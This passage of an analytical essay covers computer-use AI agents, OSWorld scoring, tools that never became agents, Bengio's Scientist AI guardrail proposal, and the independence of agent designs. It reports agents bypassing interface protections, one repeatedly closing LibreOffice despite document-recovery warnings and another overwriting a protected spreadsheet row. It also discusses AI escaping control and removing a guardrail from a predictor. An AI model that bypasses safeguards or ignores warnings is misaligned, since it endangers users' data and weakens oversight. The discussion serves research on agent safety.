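Many programs also offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands for other programs to use. With a suitable API, an agent could change the customer's address with one command containing the customer's number and the new address. The reply would show whether the change had worked. This avoids misplaced clicks and takes less computation than a dozen cycles in which the model processes a new image each time.

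However, much software has no API, and when there is one, somebody has to connect the agent to it. An agent that works through the screen can use almost any program that a person can. Anthropic gave this as its reason for teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), Franzen writes that GPT-6 Astra has the same advantage, since developers don't need to build an API integration for every application.

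Xie and colleagues tested a method between the two. Operating systems can produce an "accessibility tree", a text listing of the windows, buttons and boxes on the screen, which programs for blind users read aloud. The best model using this listing completed 12.2% of the tasks, while the best one using only screenshots completed 5.8%. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots to work better in the long run, because some software supports the listing poorly and the listing's lowest-level items alone can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

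An agent with a mouse and keyboard can also open a terminal and write code, so many agents mix the two methods. In *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these and about 37% to the visible interface. Both models failed a task that required adding approved purchases to a spreadsheet while new rules arrived by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval. XLANG Lab warns that such comparisons rest on one run per model and that the models also differ in general ability, so they don't show which method is more reliable.

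Agents that avoid the on-screen interface can also bypass protections meant for people. These two models avoided the interface in about a third of 216 runs, often after hitting an obstacle. One agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

Newer systems combine the methods on purpose. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives an agent shell commands for inspecting files and running scripts, and a mouse and keyboard for everything else.

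### The public products

Anthropic released computer use to developers in beta on 22 October 2024. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, so Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, at first for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Operator ran its own browser, so users did not have to supply a computer. Its model combined the image understanding of GPT-4o with reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the results of a few trials:

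| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a shopping list of seven items in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall, with precise times and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
| Find the same hall without these details | 3 |
| Find a house in Seattle that meets several requirements | 3 |
| Enter and format text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |

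OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before it placed an order or sent an e-mail. On sensitive sites, such as e-mail services, the user had to watch the agent work. These precautions fit Eric Horvitz's rule that a program should ask first when a mistake would have serious consequences, but they reduce the time the agent saves.

In July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which could use a terminal and a text-only browser as well as a visual browser. Google had meanwhile developed Project Mariner, an experimental agent for its Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, Mariner succeeded on up to 90.5% of tasks on real websites, compared with 87% for Operator's model. In October 2025 Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 for computer use, mainly in browsers. Perplexity built an agent into its own browser, Comet, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Atlas.

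By mid-2026 the leading products did more than browse the web. XLANG Lab names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop programs. OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in September. It demonstrated the model filling in a US tax return, searching for an apartment and making an appointment at a motor-vehicle office.

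All these products use one general model and the same few actions for every program, unlike the softbot of the 1990s or the agents in World of Bits.

Agents still need knowledge about each program. OpenAI attributed Operator's trouble with the online editor to having little training on similar interfaces, and a hint about the filters helped it find the concert hall. But the model can often get this knowledge from examples or from the user's request, so people no longer have to write a formal description of a program before the agent can try to use it.

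### How OSWorld scores a task

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested these early systems on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks. The tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. A setup script begins each task by downloading files and opening programs, so the agent starts with work already in progress. The agent then receives an instruction and acts until it stops or runs out of steps.

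A second script inspects the final state of the machine. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data to confirm that they are gone, regardless of which menus the agent used. A success earns 1 point and a failure 0, although partial success can earn a fraction. In 30 of the tasks, the user asks for something impossible, and the agent scores only if it reports this.

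The human baseline comes from computer science students who had not used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the median task took just under two minutes. Because the students were new to the software, an agent that beats their score has not necessarily matched experienced users.

The first models, which had 15 steps per task, were far behind. They often repeated the same action or became confused by unexpected windows. Scores then rose quickly:

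| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model using screenshots alone | 5.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 using the accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | 38.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |

The last figure comes from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, so it is not exactly comparable with the earlier scores or the human baseline. Still, the best agents had clearly overtaken the students on short tasks of this kind.

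An agent can also reach the right final state inefficiently. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) therefore divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to score each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Clicking had improved a great deal since 2024, but misplaced clicks were still among the agents' main failures, along with actions that did not serve the current subgoal.

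### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, to test whether agents could complete work that takes hours instead of minutes. Its 108 tasks include work with purchase orders, video editing and technical drawing. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. The benchmark provides its own copies of e-mail, banking and chat services, and a simulated user who can answer some of the agent's questions.

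Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent gets a partial score for the checkpoints it meets, but XLANG Lab counts a task as complete only if the agent meets them all. The table shows the top three models at launch, with a limit of 500 steps per task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
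| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives a cost per completed task of about $350 for Opus 4.8, $185 for Opus 4.7 and $196 for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out the time a person would need to check which tasks the agent completed.

Few of the failures came from errors in basic clicking or coding. More often, the agents forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted their work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. In XLANG Lab's breakdown of results by task length, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes.

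Agents also struggled with many short tasks. Of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, judging by the average partial score. Some of these tasks required quick reactions, as with the moving pop-up, or a visual check of an edited picture. METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks, may therefore be a poor guide to how long an agent can work at a screen.

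In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score is not comparable to Opus 4.8's 20.6% because the two numbers measure different things. The main text of the announcement does not explain the score, but a table further down labels it as partial. If all 27 checkpoints in a task counted equally, an agent that met 20 of them every time would score 74% without completing any task.

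OpenAI also used different tasks, taking only those that work offline from the August version of the benchmark. The most comparable June figure is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but that covers all 108 tasks in the earlier version. On the same measure as Astra, OpenAI lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra led its closest listed rival by 2.4 points. In speed simulations, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, which may matter more to users than the difference in scores.

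The announcement does not include the number of tasks Astra completed, and the partial score is not enough to estimate it. In June, for example, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

Other reports have blurred the same distinction. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, writes that Simular's agent Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help. The article compares Sai's 73% with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to Sol's partial score in OpenAI's table. Sai's figure is therefore probably a partial score too, in which case it does not show that Sai could complete three-quarters of the tasks on its own.

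### Later results and real customers

OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the company's tests on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is again a partial score, and it is only indirect evidence about computer use, because just 34% of the benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

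Independent tests still show large gaps in agents' abilities. OS-Omni, a benchmark published on 27 November, covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In its developers' tests, agents did much worse than people on long tasks and did not perform reliably across all these platforms, Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*.

Evidence about real use comes mainly from the companies that sell the models. When Anthropic launched computer use in 2024, it named Asana, Canva, DoorDash and three other companies as early users, some of which had tasks that took hundreds of steps. It said they were exploring the possibilities, which could mean anything from a brief trial to daily use. The most specific example was Replit, which makes programming tools and was using Claude to develop a feature that checks whether an app works by operating it while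 another agent is still building it.

Two years later, Cognition reported a similar use after adding GPT-6 Astra to Devin, its programming agent. It said the model's computer use had improved Devin's testing of software. The testimonial, which OpenAI selected for its announcement, includes no error rates or figures for the time saved.

These agents are unusually well suited to software testing. A test checks whether the buttons and menus work, so an API cannot replace the screen. A mistake usually does little harm, because the developer can reset the app and run the test again. Neither point applies to an agent that files a tax return or submits an expense claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published figures on how often customers let agents do such tasks without checking the result.

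## Tools that stayed tools

If AI tends toward agents, agents should gradually replace or at least absorb tools such as route planners, translation programs and weather models. That has happened to some tools, but many of the most widely used ones still only produce output for a person to act on.

### What outlived Shakey

SRI's researchers wrote Shakey's software for a robot, but much of it found a longer life in tools. The best-known part is A*, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each place *n* that it could explore next, A* adds the distance already covered, *g*, to an estimate of the distance left, *h*:

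*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

For each place it could explore next, A* adds the distance covered so far to the straight-line distance remaining, then explores the place with the lowest total. Suppose one partial route has covered 30 km and ends 50 km from the destination in a straight line, while another has covered 20 km and ends 70 km away. The totals are 80 and 90, so A* extends the first route. A* always finds the shortest route if it never overestimates the remaining distance, and the straight-line distance is never an overestimate because no road is shorter than a straight line.

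In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, lists later uses of the algorithm. Most route-finding programs for maps use variants of it, as do many video games and some programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. The Mars rover Curiosity plans paths around obstacles with a descendant of A* called Field D*, then follows them itself.

Researchers stopped using the STRIPS program but kept its way of describing actions by their preconditions and effects. One planner that used such descriptions scheduled production at an Australian brewery.

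Shakey's team also developed the modern form of the Hough transform, which finds straight lines in an image. It describes a line by its distance ρ from a fixed origin and the angle θ of the perpendicular to it, so every point (*x*, *y*) on the line satisfies

ρ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ

Each point on an edge in the image votes for every line that could pass through it. The points along a lane marking all vote for the same line, so that line gets far more votes than the others. Nilsson reports that cars used this method to warn drivers who were drifting out of their lane. Many newer cars also steer themselves back into the lane, and neural networks now do much of the lane detection.

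Nilsson helped build the robot, and his list dates from 2017, but the uses on it are easy to confirm. These techniques began as parts of an agent and then spread mainly as tools, which is the reverse of agentization.

### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules collected from specialists to a particular case. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for choosing antibiotics. A doctor answered the program's questions about the patient's symptoms and test results, received a list of likely bacteria and a recommended treatment, and then wrote the prescription.

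Each rule supported its conclusion with a certainty factor between 0 and 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's proposals and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

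Hospitals never used MYCIN to treat patients. A session could take half an hour of typing, and nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake. Letting the program order the drugs it recommended would have made the liability problem worse.

R1, the program that Soar's developers partly rebuilt, had more commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980, under the name XCON, to check customers' orders. For each order, it produced a complete parts list and diagrams showing where each part belonged, and staff assembled the computer. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders. Estimates of the savings, mostly from catching missing or incompatible parts, range from $25 million to $40 million a year. These estimates depend on the company's assumptions about how many mistakes its staff would otherwise have made.

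XCON disappeared along with Digital Equipment Corporation, which Compaq bought in 1998, but companies still use rule-based programs to configure the cars, servers and machinery they sell. Hospitals use similar programs to warn doctors about drug interactions. Few people call these programs AI any more, and a customer, a factory or a doctor still has to act on their output.

### Search engines, solvers and translators

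Google reported in 2025 that people were making more than five trillion web searches a year. People still choose which results to open, but Google now puts a summary written by a language model above many results, so they may not open any. Search has also become one of the tools that language-model agents use most. An agent researching a report may send dozens of queries and read the results without showing them to anyone.

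A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a program needs library A or library B, library A also needs library C, and B conflicts with C. In symbols:

(*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (¬*a* ∨ *c*) ∧ (¬*b* ∨ ¬*c*)

The solver tries a value, works out what follows and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a condition that rules out the cause. It repeats this until it can return a solution, such as installing A and C but not B, or report that there is none. Like the square-root program's corrections, this loop changes nothing outside the computation.

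Engineers use solvers to look for errors in chip designs. In other uses, ordinary software usually acts on the solver's answer. Some package managers install whatever the solver selects, and Amazon reported in 2022 that it was sending about a billion queries a day to related solvers to check customers' access rules. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed in 1992 that a solver can also be used for planning, by deciding whether any sequence of *n* actions reaches the goal. An agent can therefore use a solver as its core technique, though most solvers run in programs that are not agents.

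Machine translation produces text for people to read or for professional translators to correct. Google Translate launched in 2006 with statistical methods and began switching to neural networks in 2016. General language models can now translate too, so an agent that handles a Spanish invoice may not need a separate translation program. People still use translation programs mainly to read and write in other languages.

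### Protein structures and weather forecasts

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists use the result to interpret experiments or decide which to do next. Its public database has held more than 200 million predicted structures since 2022, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

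Agents have begun to use AlphaFold as well. In the Virtual Lab, a project published in 2025, a team of language-model agents designed small antibodies against the coronavirus. The agents built a procedure that combined two other programs with a version of AlphaFold, which still only predicted structures. The procedure produced 92 designs, which people then tested in a laboratory.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 alongside its physics-based model. A version that produces a range of possible forecasts followed in July. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

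ECMWF reported that its AI weather model, AIFS, was up to 20% better than its physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. AIFS still depends on the physics-based system to turn observations into a starting point for its forecasts. National weather services, shipping companies and electricity suppliers act on those forecasts. AIFS can't improve the weather itself, so there is no obvious way to make it an agent.

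### YouTube's recommender

YouTube's recommendation system also returns a list and leaves the choice to the viewer. The version Google described in 2016 predicted which video a viewer would watch next and for how long. A few years later, Google added a version trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for what people watch afterwards. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites this change as an example of an agent replacing a tool.

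Suppose a person is 30% likely to watch video A and 20% likely to watch video B. People who watch A usually leave after five minutes, while B starts a series that keeps viewers for 40. A program that predicts the next video ranks A first. But B is better for total viewing time, because it brings an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes, compared with 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for A.

If *s* is what the system knows about the viewer, *a* a recommended video and *R* the viewing that follows, REINFORCE adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction of

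*R* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of recommending *a*. Recommendations that lead to more viewing become more likely. The training data came from older versions of the recommender, which had made different choices. Google therefore weighted each example by π(*a* | *s*)/β(*a* | *s*), where β is the older version's probability. If the new version would recommend a video twice as often as the old one did, that example counts double.

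According to The New York Times, the Google researcher Minmin Chen said in 2019 that this was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views by nearly 1%. The gain was modest for a change of principle, but it added many hours of viewing.

The new system is much closer to an agent than a program that predicts the next video is. It chooses what people see, observes their response and chooses again to increase viewing. But its only action is to fill a list, and it learns from records of past visits instead of updating itself after every click.

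Google Maps shows that affecting the world is not enough to make a tool an agent. The same essay points out that thousands of drivers follow the app's directions and so change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. But a program that looks only for each driver's fastest route does not choose routes for their effect on later traffic.

### Which form people use

People still use search, translation, AlphaFold, weather models and rule-based configuration programs directly. Agents also call search engines, solvers and AlphaFold as components. Of the systems described here, only YouTube's recommender became a system that optimises through its own actions. The table compares these techniques with those that researchers built into agents. Its last column is a rough judgement because there is no common measure of use.

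| Core technique | Tool form | Agent form | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* search | Driving directions | Mars rover, game characters | Both |
| Logical planning | Production schedules | Shakey, Remote Agent | Tool |
| Production rules | XCON and later configuration programs | Soar's robots and simulated pilots | Tool |
| Satisfiability solving | Checks on chips and software | Planner inside an agent | Tool |
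| Image-recognition networks | Photo labels | DQN | Tool |
| Neural translation | Translated text | None of its own | Tool |
| Protein-structure prediction | AlphaFold's structures | None of its own | Tool |
| Learned weather models | AIFS forecasts | None | Tool |
| Video recommendation | Prediction of the next video | Recommender trained with REINFORCE | Agent, at YouTube |
| Language models | Answers in a chat | Programming and computer-use agents | Tool by number of users, but agents are gaining |

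Most of these rows contain well-known tools, so the number marked "tool" doesn't estimate how often techniques remain tools. The rows do show that a technique can last for decades and improve enormously without an agent replacing the tool. The components are harder to classify, because an agent that calls AlphaFold adds to the number of agents even though AlphaFold does exactly what it did when a biologist used it.

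### What the persistent tools share

Some systems may have stayed tools because the answer was all their users wanted. Someone who wants to read a letter in Japanese, for example, needs only a translation. The essay on tool AIs argues that most uses aren't like this, and that people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination without driving. YouTube also counts against this explanation, since the list of videos was the product both before and after the change. XCON doesn't fit either, because it remained a tool even though its customers wanted a working computer.

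The techniques that stayed tools may be those whose answers are easy to check. A solver's solution fits, because anyone can put the values into the formula and see whether every condition holds. But a proof that no solution exists can be much harder to check. A solver's 2016 proof for a problem about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes. AlphaFold's structures can also be slow to check, since confirming one by experiment can take months.

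A person who doesn't know the original language can't check a translation. In 2018 a federal court in Kansas threw out evidence from a car search because the officer had asked for permission through Google Translate. Its Spanish translation of "Can I search the car?" meant something closer to "Can I find the car?", and the judge was not convinced that the driver had understood. People may also check less as a tool improves. According to the essay, the more they trust it, the more likely they are to act on its answers without thinking.

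Software is the clearest counterexample. Tests make a program's output comparatively easy to check, but this helped agents because developers could use the tests as a reward in training. Easy checking seems to favour tools when a person does it and agents when a program can.

Law and liability can also reserve the action for a person. A US law of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided that the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation. This gives developers a reason to leave the decision to the doctor. But that same year, US device regulators approved an insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background dose every five minutes. Users still had to enter their meals, but the pump changed the dose of a dangerous drug without a doctor approving each change. In other cases, such as XCON, the law had nothing to do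 with the outcome, since no law stopped Digital from connecting it to a robot that assembled computers.

So none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient. It seems to matter more whether the program can take an action that improves the result, and whether its developers can measure the improvement. YouTube controlled which videos it recommended and recorded what people watched. ECMWF can measure the errors in its forecasts, but it can't control the weather.

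### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to keep advanced AI non-agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act (affordances) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by reporting probabilities.

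This makes it a more restricted tool than Holden Karnofsky's, which calculates the best action and recommends it. One part of Scientist AI, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. Another, the inference machine, estimates how likely an answer *Y* is, given a question *X*. In principle, it averages over the theories *T*, each weighted by its probability given the data *D*:

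*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) *P*(*T* | *D*)

Suppose two theories of a disease have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a drug would work with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The overall probability that the drug works is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

The training text is another problem because people lie, make mistakes and write to further their own goals. A model that imitates the text may imitate those goals too. Scientist AI would therefore record "this author wrote that the drug works" as a fact and treat "the drug works" as a separate claim that may or may not be true. It would have to explain why the author wrote the sentence, which might be because the drug works or because the author sells it.

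*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on training called consequence invariance. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people receive its answers. For example, a published election forecast can influence the vote, so if developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, training could favour those that influence voters. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so this reward would not exist.

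A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. The 2026 paper sets a limit on the probability of this:

*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training does not reward such coordination, but it doesn't measure either one.

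The limit also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished method for it.

Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components, LawZero (2026) announced. In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026), and the money will also pay for an office in Berlin. LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development in its announcement of that funding. By late 2026 it had a theory and substantial funding, but had not shown that a full Scientist AI works or can compete with ordinary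 language models.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

Even a working Scientist AI could become part of an agent, an objection Bengio and colleagues raised themselves in 2025. A user could put it in a loop much like Jaan Tallinn's "master" program, supplying the goal and the ability to act while Scientist AI provided the intelligence.

Their reply is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail as well. Before the system releases an answer or lets an agent act, it would estimate how much this would raise the probability of harm. In the 2026 version, the system withholds an answer if

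log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > α

where *p*₁ is the probability of harm if it answers, *p*₀ the probability if it does not, and α the threshold. If an answer would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the left side is about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would give no answer.

The 2025 paper adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It also calls for security measures, laws and international treaties, because no technical safeguard can prevent misuse on its own.

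LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also allows for agents built on top of its predictor. Separate code would handle actions such as searching or using tools, subject to the guardrail. People could inspect that code, whereas they can't easily find a goal hidden in a neural network's weights. But Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and the safety of such agents from their mathematical argument.

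Their reply therefore addresses accidents better than it addresses someone deliberately turning the predictor into an agent. A hospital or laboratory that wants a safe agent has good reason to keep the guardrail. But someone who has a copy of the predictor and wants an agent without limits can leave the guardrail out, and would then need only a short loop like those programmers already put around language models.

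## Whether the cases are independent

Logical planners, production rules, BDI programs, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and language models have all served as the core of an agent. If five groups of researchers arrived at the agent loop separately, a common pressure would be a likely explanation, but if four of them copied the first, the five cases would be little more evidence for one than a single case. Before counting the cases, we therefore have to work out how much of their similarity comes from inheritance.

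### Convergence and common descent

Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies and fins, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from land mammals. Each lineage evolved the shape separately because it suits fast swimming, a process biologists call convergence. Dolphins and porpoises also look alike, but they inherited their shape from a common ancestor, so they count as only one case of that shape evolving.

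The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution had to turn out as it did. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution and the potential of the primitive* quotes a passage in which he imagined erasing the history of life back to an ancient sea and letting it run again. If every replay closely resembled the original, the outcome was more or less inevitable. Gould expected the replays to differ radically, but Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is "remarkably predictable", citing how often convergence occurs.

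Nobody can replay evolution or the history of AI, but separate lineages can partly substitute for replays. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, accept this under the right conditions, but object that proponents of convergence lump together cases with different causes. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015), the classic examples of repeated evolution often involve close relatives. Such species may evolve the same feature partly because they began with similar bodies. *Convergent and parallel evolution in life habit of the scallops* calls this parallelism and reserves "convergence" for lineages whose ancestors differed.

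AI systems, like biological lineages, can also be independent in one respect and related in another. Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, but both inherited related genes that control how eyes develop.

### How copying weakens the evidence

Suppose that nine techniques in ten would produce a successful agent if there were strong pressure toward agents, and three in ten if there were none. Each technique that produces one then favours the pressure hypothesis by 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. With *k* independent cases, the odds multiply:

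odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 3ᵏ

Five independent cases favour the hypothesis by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If the five belong to only two independent lineages, they favour it by 3², or 9 to 1. Someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 10% chance would raise this to about 96% if all five cases were independent, but only to 50% if there were two lineages.

Copying can also be partial. Let *c* be the probability that a group would have built an agent simply because it followed earlier work, whether or not there was any other pressure. The ratio for that case becomes

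[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3]

The table applies this to five cases, of which the first is fully independent and the other four share the same value of *c*.

| Probability of copying in each later case | Combined odds for the pressure hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | About 14 to 1 |
| 80% | About 5 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that adding another agent to the list matters much less than knowing whether its designers followed earlier agents.

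An inherited feature may also persist because it is useful. Many cave fish have lost the eyes their ancestors had, which shows that inherited features can disappear. Developers of language-model agents dropped STRIPS's logical operators and Soar's hand-written rules but kept the loop. This is weak evidence that the loop is useful, because anyone who still wanted an agent had to keep it.

### Inventions made more than once

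Historians and sociologists have studied a similar question about inventions. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas therefore asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

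The loop around a language model looks similar. Once a model could write commands and a computer could run them, connecting the two was an obvious next step, and several hobbyists seem to have taken it. But the six railway inventors all started with the same two parts, so their agreement is evidence of what people tend to do with a motor and a railway, and much weaker evidence of what they would have built with other parts.

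Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, adds that discovery depends on enough researchers turning their attention to the problem, as well as on accumulated knowledge and tools. He also notes that scientists who work far apart still respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". In AI, one such force is the usefulness of agents, which would count as convergence pressure. Another is the idea of what AI is for, which researchers pass on to one another. Both could lead two groups to build agents without either copying the other's design.

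Merton had gone further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that those made only once need a special explanation. If we applied the same rule here and treated every tool that never became an agent as an exception still to be explained, no tool could count against the pressure hypothesis.

Groups with no contact would provide a better test. *Progression of the Inevitable*, a post by Kelly, reports that continents with little or no communication in ancient times developed technologies in much the same order. AI has no such isolated groups to compare. In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum, who entered the field in 1956, recalls that in AI's first decade "almost everyone in the field knew almost everyone", and that they all read one another's papers and reports.

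### From the General Problem Solver to reinforcement learning

Shakey and Soar have a common ancestor in the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. It compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and made the action's unmet conditions into new goals, a strategy called means-ends analysis. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson combined this strategy with logical theorem proving to make STRIPS, Shakey's planner, and Newell built on his own earlier work in Soar. The similarity between Shakey and Soar is therefore closer to biological parallelism, in which related lineages separately evolve similar traits, than to convergence, in which distantly related lineages do.

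BDI agents have a partly separate origin in Michael Bratman's philosophy. However, the Procedural Reasoning System came from SRI, like Shakey, and Bratman's co-authors David Israel and Martha Pollack also worked there. SRI had already worked for years on the problem the system's developers took up, which was how to act on a plan in a changing world. The University of Washington's softbot drew more directly on the Shakey work, since its planner described commands much as STRIPS had described movements.

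Rodney Brooks rejected Shakey's central model and planner, so he didn't copy its design, but he shared its purpose, a mobile robot that acts by itself. Feigenbaum telephoned several well-known roboticists to ask about Shakey's "grandchildren", and all of them said their robots belonged to the family. They said so for an event in Shakey's honour, which may have made them generous, but it is still hard to treat their robots as unrelated.

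Many of these projects also shared sponsors. DARPA paid for Shakey and later for the simulated pilots built with Soar. NASA contributed to Shakey, flew Remote Agent and explored using the Procedural Reasoning System for the shuttle. Militaries and space agencies have practical reasons to want machines that can act where people are absent or in danger, so their demand is a real pressure to build agents. But repeated requests from the same few customers do not each count as an independent case.

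Reinforcement learning is the clearest exception to this family tree, because it combines two lines of research that don't depend on the General Problem Solver. The first is the psychology of trial and error. Around 1900 Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes and found that they gradually came to repeat the movements that had let them out. The second is control theory, where Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to choose a series of actions by calculating the value of each state. Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto, Christopher Watkins and others brought the two together in the 1980s.

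This independence supports the pressure hypothesis less than it might seem to. The psychologists began with an animal and the control theorists with a machine to steer, and the animal and the machine both already acted and received feedback. A method that grew out of these problems would produce agents with or without a general pressure, so the ratio for such a method is closer to 1 to 1 than to 3 to 1. The image-recognition network inside DQN is better evidence because it began as a tool.

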